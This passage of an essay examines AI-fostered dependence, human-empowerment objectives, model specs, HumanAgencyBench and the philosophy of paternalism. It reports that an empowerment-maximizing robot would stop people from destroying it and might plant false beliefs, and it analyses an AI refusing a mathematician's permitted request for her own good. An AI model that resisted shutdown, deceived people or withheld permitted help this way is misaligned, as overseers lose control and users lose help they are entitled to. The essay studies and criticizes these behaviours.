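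It also doesn't measure whether people know what their actions will do. If a helper swaps the rooms overnight, each door still leads to exactly one room, so Hana keeps her 2 bits. But she walks into the kitchen when she wants the library. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that relabelling can leave the information unchanged while the success rate falls to zero.

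Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals she could attain, given what she knows and how well she chooses. For each possible goal, they take the probability that she would attain it if she tried and square it. They then add up the squares and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of *k* goals has log₂ *k* bits of power, so four such goals give 2 bits. A choice between two certain prizes gives 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different prizes between them, gives 0 bits, because she can get each prize with probability ½ and 4 × (½)² = 1. In a small simulation, a robot that followed this measure fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped out of the person's way in all five training runs, without knowing where she wanted to go.

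Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), calculates how many options such a robot would offer someone who makes mistakes. With plain empowerment as its goal, the robot would keep adding options. The new measure makes it stop, but rather late. Someone who picks the dish she wants 95% of the time when choosing between two would be offered about 18, and would then get the dish she wanted only about half the time.

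An assistant that gives one person more options can also take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the scarce meeting rooms, so her colleagues can't arrange their own work. They simulated an assistant that moved boxes to help one person while a bystander pursued their own goals. Depending on the set-up, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same.

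Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by giving extra weight to people with little power. In the simplest version, someone with *W* bits of power counts as 2^−*W* units of powerlessness, and the robot tries to keep the total low. Two people with one bit each, meaning a choice between two options, make a total of 1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person alone counts as 1, so the total rises no matter how many options the other gets. But three people with one bit each make a total of 1.5. If one of them loses her only choice and the other two get five options each, the total falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, so the robot will prefer that outcome.

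A stronger weighting replaces 2^−*W* with 2^−ξ*W*. ξ would have to be about 33 to keep the loss of one person's last choice from being outweighed by any gains to eight billion others who also start with one bit. At that value, the robot would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful person alive.

Heitzig and Potham also found that their robot would often let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help for good. An AI that maximizes people's power may therefore take away their power over the AI. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals.

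Even a much better measure would cover only part of what people could lose to a kind AI. Suppose Underhill's humanoids would carry out any of a million different orders. He would have about 20 bits, far more than he had with a hammer, but he would soon forget how to mend a screen door, and nobody would need him to. The robot that carries someone to any room she names gives her as many bits as the one that clears her path. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it had a small chance of starting to behave randomly. This would give it a reason to teach people to manage without it, although a perfectly reliable AI would then be planning for a breakdown that won't happen.

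### What developers ask of their models

The companies that make today's assistants mostly rely on written instructions about dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. This changes if the person has said they want to get better at programming, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

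OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses dependence largely in the context of relationships. A section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", covers people who treat the assistant as a companion. OpenAI wants its models to support these people's connections with others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. For schoolwork, how much help the model should give depends largely on who set it up. In one example, a developer has told the model to act as a mathematics tutor and give only hints, and it should keep doing so even when a student demands the full solution.

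Neither approach would reliably help Marek, whose daughter, Ania, asks an AI about her lights instead of ringing him. Ania isn't emotionally attached to the AI. She would probably endorse asking it each question about a fuse, but she might not endorse having stopped ringing her father. An assistant could notice this only if it considered months of requests together and knew that Marek used to do the repairs.

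Students can also choose to have answers withheld. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT, Anthropic a learning mode for Claude, and Google a guided learning mode for Gemini. In these modes the assistant asks questions, gives hints and takes the student through a problem in steps. The tutor trials suggest that this kind of help can avoid the harm that ready answers do, at least for students who use it. Students can turn ChatGPT's study mode on and off during a conversation, which leaves the decision with them, but a student who turns it on early in the term may turn it off when a deadline is close.

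Written rules also have to change what a model does. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 wrote the test messages, and AI models, often including the one being tested, judged the replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 2023 constitution in 84% of cases, and GPT-4.1 followed the 2025 Model Spec in 79%. Some failures came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI had told its models to give only generic advice in emergencies, so the judges marked them down for explaining how to perform CPR. A rule against fostering dependence could misfire in the same way if a model took it to mean it should send a frightened patient elsewhere.

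### HumanAgencyBench

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support people's agency. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each reply, starting from ten points and deducting for faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
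| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a user who asked not to be told the answer | 33.5% |
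| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as, say, the user's boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best on the test overall but worst on accepting unusual priorities, such as a love of palindromes. They averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 42.5% for Google's models, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway.

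The scores did not rise steadily as models became more capable. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 asked far more clarifying questions than most older ones. But Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude Sonnet 4, a later model, scored 12.7%. Following instructions well also raised scores on some behaviours and lowered them on others. xAI's models did well where doing what users want also supports their agency, but came last on the two behaviours that most require a model to resist the user's request.

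These models are all old now. The benchmark tests single replies, so it can't show whether anyone became more or less able to run their own life. It also builds in disputed judgments. A user who asks for a decision because she is exhausted may not feel that a refusal supports her agency, and refusing her for her own good could be paternalistic. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, they agreed with one another less than o3 agreed with their average. The learning test is easier to defend, because its imaginary users had asked for guidance without the answer. The typical model explained everything and gave the answer at the end.

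### Who pays for restraint

Companies have commercial reasons to build assistants that give people the answer. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from what is good for people. They want governments and businesses to favour tools that increase people's autonomy over AIs that act on their own. Their argument is about the whole economy, and they have no data on assistants that withhold help.

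Claude users who left ratings tended to like conversations in which they handed over their judgment. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made it flatter people more, against OpenAI's own rules. Ahmed and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that incentives may also explain why newer Claude models became more willing to accept close relationships with users, though they couldn't see how Anthropic had trained the models.

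An assistant that holds back can still sell. The programmers preferred the assistant that interrupted them less, and people who want to drive pay instructors to teach them to do it on their own. But many people who ask for an essay only want the essay, not the ability to write one. Even a nonprofit would lose some students to other companies' assistants if its own made them write their essays themselves.

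## Whether withholding help is itself paternalistic

Some requests concern a person's life's work. Vera, a mathematician, has spent ten years trying to prove one theorem, and she asks the AI to finish the proof. The AI could do it in a second, but it declines because it predicts that she will be happier in five years if she finds the proof herself.

An AI that refuses to help Vera so that her life will have meaning ranks its own idea of her good above hers, though she never asked it to look after her happiness. Williamson's humanoids similarly took Underhill's tools because they ranked his safety above his wishes. If refusing Vera is paternalistic, people who fear that a kind AI would take over their lives can hardly recommend such refusals as the solution.

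### Correcting a mistake and overruling a choice

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against such treatment in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may restrict an adult's liberty to protect other people, but not for the adult's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, sets Mill's view beside that of General Hershey, who ran the American military draft and thought "a fellow should be compelled to become better". Mill would let the AI reason or even plead with Vera, but not compel her.

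Dworkin later set out three conditions for paternalism in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "Paternalism" (2002). You treat someone paternalistically if your act or omission interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she hasn't consented, and you act only because you think it will be good for her. The AI's refusal clearly meets the last two conditions. The first is harder to apply, because Vera is as free to work on her theorem as she was before the AI existed. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what the father has interfered with.

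Mill allowed people to stop a man from crossing an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. The philosopher Joel Feinberg generalized this, arguing that others may interfere with a choice that is ignorant or involuntary but must respect a voluntary one. A related view allows interference with mistakes about facts but not with mistakes about values, so you may restrain a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. If Vera wrongly believes that the AI will supply only one missing step, a sentence is enough to correct her. But she makes no factual mistake if she knows what she will get and would rather have the proof than go on looking for it.

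Compared with a superintelligence, though, everybody is ignorant and reasons badly. Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, points out that few decisions meet all of Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice, which include knowing the relevant facts, being calm and thinking carefully. An AI that applied these conditions strictly could treat Vera like the man on the bridge whenever it disagreed with her. The AI should ask only whether she understands this choice about as well as people understand other large decisions, such as getting married.

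A common argument against paternalism is that the authorities don't know enough about individual lives. Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, thinks governments can rely only on rough generalizations, such as that health usually matters more than sweets. They can't know that Mortimer has just lost his job and really needs the chocolate cake. A superintelligence might know all about Mortimer, so the objection to its paternalism must be that the decision is his, even if the AI would make it better. Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life was best "because it is his own mode", not because it was the best in itself.

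### Can a refusal wrong anyone?

In 2000 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued that you can treat people paternalistically just by not helping them. Suppose a friend asks you to help build some shelves, and you refuse because you think learning carpentry would be good for him and you don't trust him to learn without a push. Without forcing him to do anything, you have put your judgment in place of his on a matter that is his to decide, because you think yours is better. Refusing because you were tired would not be paternalistic. Hausman gives an example closer to Vera's case, in which a student, Martha, won't help Mary with a mathematics problem because she thinks Mary should work it out herself.

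An omission can steer someone as effectively as an action. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains that someone who withholds information for another person's good has compared what that person would do with and without it, and chosen the result that they, the withholder, prefer. The AI makes the same comparison when it decides not to show Vera the proof.

Others think that refusing someone a favour doesn't wrong them. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, tests this view with a story about Fatima, who loves loud concerts and is losing her hearing. She can get to tonight's concert only in her friend Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys to protect her ears. The keys are his, so he doesn't seem to wrong her. Groll thinks he does wrong her, because only a competent adult, or someone she authorizes, has the right to act purely for her good.

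In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022) objects that this would cast suspicion on Amy, who gives a colleague a book for his birthday just to make him happy. Sheintul suggests that if Rob violates any right, it is Fatima's right not to have others take over her decisions, such as whether to risk her hearing. This account is better because it explains why Amy's present is ordinarily harmless but becomes an imposition if her colleague has asked not to be given a book and she thinks he ought to read more.

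The view that refusing a favour wrongs nobody still has some force, because helpers have lives of their own. Rob may want his car, and Hausman notes that Martha saves herself trouble by refusing. People are entitled to spend their evenings as they like without defending every refusal. An AI that can finish the proof in a second without giving anything up can't offer these reasons for refusing. Vera also has nobody else who can finish her proof, whereas Mary can ask another classmate.

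Even an owner's rights over something can be limited when no one else can supply it. Robert Nozick, who defended strong property rights, thought that if every water hole in a desert but one dried up, the owner of the last one could not charge whatever he liked. Vera has a weaker claim, because she won't die without her proof. But suppose the librarian at the only library in the country refused to fetch her a book because she would learn more by working out its contents for herself. Most people would think the librarian owed her the book. A benevolent AI exists to help people, as a library exists to serve its readers. The AI can refuse help that would endanger others, but Vera's own good is a poor reason to refuse her once she has considered it and disagreed.

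Giving people more options can be paternalistic too. Shiffrin mentions people who ask not to have certain options because they fear temptation, and get them anyway from someone who thinks resisting would improve their character. If Vera had told the AI never to mention the proof, it would override her judgment by continuing to offer it. Yudkowsky's case for restraint in *Free to Optimize* rests on a wish of this kind, "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent." An AI that holds back because Vera has this wish is doing what she wants. The case is harder when she wants to run her own life in general and also wants the proof tonight.

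### Four ways to answer Vera

Refusing may not even achieve what the AI hopes. Vera was trying to discover something nobody knew, but she now knows the AI could tell her at any moment. She may be angry and work with less heart than before. And if she only wants to learn how the argument goes before she retires, she gains nothing from another five years of failure.

A hint could serve her much better. She may have spent six years relying on an intermediate result that is false, and be happy to go on alone once she knows. *31 Laws of Fun* advises that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out doesn't always help them, which is a reason to offer a small amount first. But the AI must say that it is holding something back, because passing off the hint as all it knew would be lying to her as well as refusing. Even one sentence may give an expert the whole proof, so she should decide how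 large a hint she wants.

The AI could also warn Vera and then comply. It might say that some people regret reading the answer to a problem they love, and that she won't be able to forget it. This treats her as someone who can weigh reasons. But Cholbi cites George Tsai's argument that even good reasons can be disrespectful if their timing or tone leaves a person no room to think. A superintelligence could probably talk Vera out of almost anything, so a long and brilliant warning might amount to a refusal. The warning should be short and given only once, and she should be able to check it, perhaps by talking to other mathematicians who have read such proofs.

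Complying at once is right for most requests, since a warning before every calculation would be very irritating. It would also be right if Vera had already thought it over and told the AI so. But if she asks at three in the morning after a terrible day, the AI could reasonably ask whether she wants the proof now or after breakfast, because waiting would take only a few hours and she can't undo reading it. If she still wants it now, the AI should give it to her immediately.

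The AI also needs to know whether Vera has changed her mind or is failing to stick to her decision. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son to avoid drink. If he has already decided to stay sober, she might hide a message from a friend inviting him to a bar. If he hasn't decided, she might exaggerate the dangers of alcohol until he does. Both are deceptions, but Cholbi thinks the second is worse because it interferes with the son's choice of aim, not just with how he pursues it. Similarly, withholding the proof is less serious if Vera still wants to find it herself but has lost her nerve for the night than if she no longer cares who finds it.

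So the AI should normally offer Vera a hint or the whole proof, warn her briefly, and do as she says.

### When an unused shortcut spoils the game

A better argument for restraint doesn't depend on the AI knowing what is good for Vera. In a post about harmful options, which he summarized in *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky argued that a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who never use it. His example was a computer game with a corridor, always visible out of the corner of your eye, that leads past every enemy to the goal and gives you all the same rewards. You could refuse to use it, but every fight would then be one you had chosen not to skip. If this is right, being free to say no doesn't protect players who want a real challenge.

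Later research has weakened some of his other evidence. He thought people choosing from fourteen desserts would enjoy their choice less than people choosing from two, because they would have to pass up thirteen. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments on the effects of having many options and found an average effect of almost zero, though it varied a good deal between experiments. He also recalled a study in which people who resisted a cookie did worse on later mental tests. In 2016, researchers at 23 laboratories tested the general idea that self-control uses up mental energy and found hardly any effect.

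The corridor spoils the game regardless of either finding, because it changes what the player is doing. A man who walks twenty miles home after the last bus has gone is walking because he has to, but if he could have taken a bus, he would be walking for exercise. Plenty of people enjoy exercise, though, and runners don't seem to mind that cars are faster. So the corridor is a serious loss mainly to people who wanted the effort to be necessary.

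Vera could avoid much of this by asking the AI to hide her corridor, but she can't hide everyone else's. Suppose she belongs to a seminar of ten people. Before each meeting, every member either struggles with a hard problem or asks the AI for the answer. Struggling is worth one point for each other member who also struggled, because the pleasure comes from comparing wrong turns. Reading the answer is worth five points whatever the others do.

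If all ten struggle, each gets nine points and nobody wants to switch. If four give up, the remaining six have five companions each and do equally well either way. If one more gives up, the last five have only four companions each and would do better to ask the AI. Everyone then asks the AI and gets five points, although everyone could have had nine. No member can bring back the old seminar alone, even though each is free to choose.

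They can prevent this without a ban, because each would gladly keep a promise to struggle as long as the others kept it. A contest for a prize is harder to protect. Suppose each of ten contestants gains two points by using the AI, whatever the others do, and takes one point from each of the others by making their work look slow. Each contestant does better by using it, but if all ten do, they each end up with 2 − 9 = −7 points. A promise won't hold here, because everyone gains by breaking it. The contestants need a rule with penalties, like the rules against drugs in sport.

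Hausman thinks Mill would have accepted some coercion to achieve collective goods. A limit on help isn't paternalistic if people adopt it to protect something they share, rather than to improve one another. But it can be unfair to contestants who care only about the results, and that purpose can't justify keeping a theorem from engineers who need it.

How many people a limit on the AI's help should cover depends on how many have to cooperate to keep an activity going. Ten willing people can run a seminar even if a million others in their city ask the AI for everything. Discovery is much more fragile, because one person anywhere can end Vera's search by asking for the proof and publishing it. This is the best case for limiting everybody, but the limit could be narrow. The AI could show the proof to anyone who asked, on the condition that they keep it to themselves until somebody needs it for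 a practical purpose, much as readers of a detective novel are expected not to reveal the ending.

### Promises to yourself

Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering the ship towards them. Psychiatric patients sometimes sign a Ulysses contract, agreeing while well to treatment they may resist when ill. Cholbi thinks this consent keeps later forced treatment from being paternalistic. Vera could make a similar arrangement, though one less drastic than the Werewolf Contract in Wright's novel. She could tell the AI in January to withhold the proof until December, however much she begs.

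Suppose she begs for the proof in June. She may be having the bad week she foresaw, or she may have learned that she is seriously ill and want to know how the proof ends. In the second case, she has a reason she didn't consider in January, and the AI should release her. To avoid judging her reasons, it could give her the proof at a week's notice, like the friend who returns the key to the drinks cupboard a day after you ask. A week would outlast most bad moods without holding her to a decision she had come to regret.

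Some women who hope to give birth without pain relief agree on a code word with their partner or midwife. They can scream for an epidural without getting one, but if they say the word, everybody knows they mean it. This is a sensible model for an AI that withholds help, because the woman decides beforehand which of her later requests will count and can still change her mind.

Most people may not bind themselves even when they can. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account in which they would lose their deposits if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. Such contracts can help some people keep their resolutions, but they don't provide others who share the struggle.

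### Separate communities, children and votes

People who want to limit the AI's help, but not alone, could live in communities that agree on what to accept. Among the Amish, Christian communities in North America that restrict modern technology, each church district decides which machines to allow. Some permit a telephone in a shed but not in the house. Under a benevolent AI, one community might accept every kind of medicine but no mathematical proofs, while another accepted everything. Nozick imagined a utopia made up of many such communities, each with its own rules and each free for anyone to leave.

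A right to leave makes strict rules much easier to defend, provided people can use it. They need to know what life is like elsewhere, and to have somewhere to live and the skills to manage there. A superintelligence could supply all of these, but it couldn't make leaving painless. If Vera came to hate the rules of her valley and her husband loved them, she would have to choose between the proof and her marriage.

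If Vera is free to leave the valley, she can walk into the next one and read the proof by evening, so she is almost as close to the corridor as she was at home. The valley could have a one-month waiting period for leaving, which would discourage people from going in a moment of frustration, but holding anyone much longer would begin to look like imprisonment.

Mill applied his principle only to adults, and Groll sees nothing wrong with a father stopping his ten-year-old daughter from going to a deafening concert. Refusing to do a child's homework is therefore much easier for an AI to justify than refusing Vera. But children don't choose their valley, and parents who raise a child with very little help may be deciding what kind of adult she can become. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice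 William Douglas objected that the children might have wanted to stay and that the court should consider their views. Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning adults should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them.

By that standard, children in the stricter valley should get all the medicine they need, learn about life outside and have a real chance to leave when they grow up. The standard also applies to the other valley. A girl there who has always been given answers on request may find at eighteen that she can't stay with a hard problem for an hour, and so can't take part in Vera's seminar. Her parents also made a choice on her behalf when they let her have whatever she asked for.

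If everyone stays in one place, they may have to vote. Suppose 60 of a valley's 100 adults vote that the AI should give proofs to nobody. The AI can follow the vote without imposing its own judgment, but the other 40 still go without something it could easily give them. If the 60 want to protect a search they enjoy together, they are asking their neighbours for a sacrifice and should keep it as small as possible. A ban on publishing proofs would probably be enough, and the other 40 could still read them at home. If the 60 think the others will lead more meaningful lives without proofs, they are as paternalistic as an AI that refuses Vera.

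Any limit on how much a superintelligence helps should expire unless people renew it, so that children who have grown up in the meantime get a say. A majority also shouldn't be able to deny someone else relief from pain or illness to make life more interesting. Rules that leave some suffering in place are hard to justify even when they apply only to people who agreed to them, and harder when they apply to people who didn't.

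### Are we just used to it?

The voters would all have grown up with hard problems and may be defending them out of habit. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a *reversal test* for this kind of bias, which they applied to making people more intelligent. Someone who thinks that would be bad should ask whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. If that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly higher or lower. If they can't, they may just prefer what they are used to.

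The test works well against the view that people already get exactly the right amount of help. Few mathematicians who dislike AI proofs would close the libraries to give their students the satisfaction of rediscovering calculus, so they need to explain why help should stop at libraries and computers. In the 1840s, when doctors began to use ether and chloroform in childbirth, the Philadelphia obstetrician Charles Meigs objected that labour pain was natural and useful. Some women still prefer to give birth without drugs, but hardly anyone would now deny pain relief to those who want it.

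The reversal test is less damaging to someone who wants much more help than people have now, but not total help. Yudkowsky would like to abolish ageing and still leave people to steer their own lives, so he isn't defending the present level. He can also explain why more help might be good up to the point where a person's effort stops affecting what happens, and bad beyond it. Bostrom and Ord accepted that a good explanation can answer the test. They also allowed for losses caused by the change itself. These matter to Vera, who has given ten years to her theorem, but they are a reason to introduce help gradually, and they don't apply to a student who hasn't chosen a subject.

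Bostrom and Ord proposed a second version, the *double reversal test*, for cases where people reject a change in either direction. Suppose a lasting fever makes everyone slower at mathematics, and the AI compensates by doing half of every proof. Years later the fever passes. People could now keep the AI's help and get results faster than ever, or give it up and work as they did before the fever. By then they would be used to the help, so if they still wanted to give it up, habit could not be the reason.

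They would probably answer differently for different kinds of help. If the AI had also started curing cancers during the fever, nobody would ask it to stop. Engineers would want to keep getting their theorems on time. But a woman whose broken leg has healed gives up her crutches even if she has grown used to them, and Vera might be glad to have her half of the proof back.

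## Changing people instead of limiting the AI

Vera would have no reason to take back her half of the proof if she were as clever as the AI, or if she no longer cared who proved her theorem. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky advises keeping far superior minds well away from people, or else changing people's emotions so that "they don't mind being unnecessary". He also hoped that people would one day grow into superior minds, and that the first superintelligence would be a machine with no experiences, so nobody would need to see it as a rival.

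### Growing into a Mind

The citizens of Banks's Culture don't get smarter as they age. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky suspects that this has something to do with why they eventually choose to die. He would have them grow into Minds at a "eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", meaning a pace that makes for a good life. Under his laws of fun, people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of what they have already experienced, but no faster than they can get used to being smarter.

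Suppose Ines, the doctor in the remote province, became a hundred times cleverer overnight. Her favourite novels would seem as simple as nursery rhymes, and her husband's conversation might bore her. She would have lost much of what she loved before finding anything to replace it. If the change took two centuries instead, she could outgrow the novels by discovering better ones, and her husband could grow with her.

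Suppose also that ability could be measured on a single scale, and that the AI scored a million times higher than Ines. If she doubled her ability every ten years and the AI didn't improve, she would catch up in about 200 years, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. But if the AI improved at the same rate, it would always be a million times ahead. So anyone improving at that rate could catch the AI only if it stopped improving or slowed down.

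Catching up would help most with the problem of a ruler nobody can overrule. An assembly whose members could understand all of the AI's thousand plans a year would no longer have to approve them on trust. Catching up would do less for people who want to stand out. Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) points out that even people who could have almost anything they wanted couldn't all come first in a contest. Catching up might also leave people less needed than before. If Ania grew into a Mind, she could mend her own lights without asking her father or the AI.

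### Whoever rises fastest

Another difficulty, raised by the first commenter on *Amputation of Destiny*, is that among six billion people, at least one would want to become a Mind as fast as possible. That person would get there long before the rest and could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary, just as the AI had. Limiting people to a pace they can absorb doesn't solve this, because some people can absorb changes faster than others.

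Suppose Ines and Boris start with equal ability, but she doubles hers every ten years and he doubles his every five. After fifty years, she is 32 times as able as when she started, but he is 32 times as able as she is. After a century, he is 1,024 times as able as she is.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI could fence off people who grow too fast, or slow down their experience of time. Slowing them down would be easiest if their minds ran on computers. If Boris's mind ran at half speed, he would still double his ability every five years as he experienced them, but ten years would pass for Ines, so they would stay level. Another commenter objected that everyone would want their own time to run as fast as possible. Someone who skips a thousand years on the way to becoming a Mind has lost a thousand years of being human, though the commenter conceded that they could have the years back later. But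 Boris couldn't get back everything he missed, because if he had a daughter who lived at normal speed, her eighteen years of childhood would feel like nine to him.

A common limit on how fast people can increase their intelligence would be simpler. The commenter who raised the problem thought it "an odd moral stance" to restrict one person's intelligence because someone else isn't ready for it. That objection seems right if the only reason for the limit is that Ines doesn't want to feel inferior. But Yudkowsky pointed out that if Boris can increase his intelligence as fast as he likes, Ines may have to increase hers faster than she likes to keep up. If they are competing for a post on the council, each has a reason to hurry because the other might, and both could end up with more intelligence than they can absorb. A limit would protect them from this race, but it would also hold Boris below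 the pace that suits him, so it should apply only where people compete or where one person could dominate the others.

If everybody were raised to the same ever-improving standard, people could still stand out through what they care about and how hard they work. Identical twins often have similar abilities but quite different careers for these reasons. A later commenter went too far in thinking that nobody could stand out except by luck or by already being famous.

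Separate communities would let Boris grow at his own pace among people like him, and Ines would keep her standing in her own province. But the commenter warned that society would splinter into groups that could no longer deal with one another. If Boris's sister stayed behind, he might find her company as limited as a small child's. The slower community would also need protection from people who could outwit any guard it appointed, so the AI would probably have to guard the border.

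Ines might instead accept that Boris is ahead. One reader told Yudkowsky that he didn't expect to be the main character anyway, so he didn't see why he should care. Another recalled a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. The Mind says it could, but argues that this doesn't diminish his achievement. If the argument persuades him, the Mind's ability will bother him less, without anyone operating on his brain.

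### Editing the wish to be needed

Argument might not help Marek, who knows that his daughter's AI is better with fuse boxes and still wishes she would ring him. In Bostrom's plastic utopia, he could remove the wish. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared life's practical demands to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He asked whether people without those demands would become "contented pleasure blobs", and thought that living well in such a world might require them to give up or rethink some of their values.

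Marek could make himself *feel* needed, but the feeling would be mistaken, like the novelist's pride in her secretly arranged sales. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes the danger that engineered feelings of meaning might be pleasant but "objectively wrong". Marek could instead stop wanting to be needed, which would require no false belief. Or he could keep the wish and come to care more about other things.

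Those things might be what Bostrom calls *quiet values*, subtler reasons for acting such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent needs hide these reasons as the sun hides the stars, and that people could become more sensitive to them once the urgent needs are gone. This is more attractive than removing a wish, because Marek would gain an interest without having to stop caring about his daughter's lights.

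Yudkowsky wanted people to change their emotions eventually, since he didn't expect anyone to want chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. But *Changing Emotions* (January 2009) argues that such changes are much harder than they sound. His main example is a man who wants a woman's brain as well as a woman's body. Yudkowsky thought this would mean rearranging trillions of synapses, and that the new brain might not be able to make sense of the old one's memories. To remain the same person, the man might need a more complicated brain that could work in both ways.

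A transgender woman replied that he had assumed too readily that gendered behaviour is built into the brain at birth, when much of it may be social. Someone else thought a person who wanted the experience could simply decide that they were still themselves. Neither reply solves the problem that emotions are connected. Marek's wish to be needed may be part of what makes him remember Ania's birthday, worry when she is ill and turn up on Sundays. If he removed it carelessly, he might stop minding that she doesn't ring but also stop caring whether he sees her.

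He might then be content. "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back," Yudkowsky warns, so the new Marek's happiness with the operation would be poor evidence that it was a good idea. A better test would be to make the change wear off after a month. Marek could judge it during the month, and again afterward with his old feelings and his memories of the change. If he approved both times, he would have a good reason to make it permanent. If he approved only once, he would have no neutral version of himself to consult, and should probably wait.

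Yudkowsky generally advises changing the world around people before changing their minds, and then preferring small changes to large ones. For Marek, that would mean having Ania's AI sometimes send her to him before anyone alters his brain.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers have studied a milder form of this problem, in which people come to want only what they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we measure the fox's welfare only by whether he gets what he wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest hardly justifies keeping them from him.

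Not every adjustment of this kind is a mistake. A dancer who injures her knee at thirty and comes to love teaching has adapted well. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* uses ancient Greek philosophy to defend some adaptive preferences. The Stoics advised people not to set their hearts on what they couldn't control. In a blog review of *Deep Utopia*, Peter McCluskey thought Bostrom should have made more of the fact that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. McCluskey also expects his own feelings about purpose to change a lot if he lives for millions of years.

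Elster's chapter on the fox opens with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which asks for serenity to accept what people cannot change and courage to change what they can. The dancer can't change her knee, but people who are still deciding what kind of AI to build, or how much to let it do, can change their situation. If they learned not to mind being useless, they might overlook a better arrangement.

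### The maid and the actor

Suppose Agnes, a housemaid in 1890, says she would hate to run a shop. Nobody would lend her the money for one, and she has heard since childhood that girls like her are happiest in service. Tomas, an actor, spent twenty years desperate to be famous and couldn't enjoy his friends' success. At fifty, he notices that he no longer reads his reviews. Both are content with a modest position, but most people would worry about Agnes and congratulate Tomas.

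*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) offers a way to tell such cases apart. For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for yourself what is valuable and living accordingly. A preference is not your own if its explanation works only while you are unaware of it. The fox can't sincerely believe the grapes are sour while recognizing that he calls them sour only because he can't reach them. Someone who deliberately shapes their own character to suit their circumstances can know why their preferences changed and still hold them.

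Tomas can admit that he gave up on fame partly because he wasn't going to get it, and still be glad to be rid of the envy. If Agnes dislikes the idea of having a shop only because she has never noticed that nobody would let her have one, pointing this out should unsettle her. She may start to want a shop, or find other reasons to stay, such as being fond of the family and hating arithmetic. So her preference could pass the test, and Tomas's could fail it if he has only persuaded himself that famous actors are all miserable.

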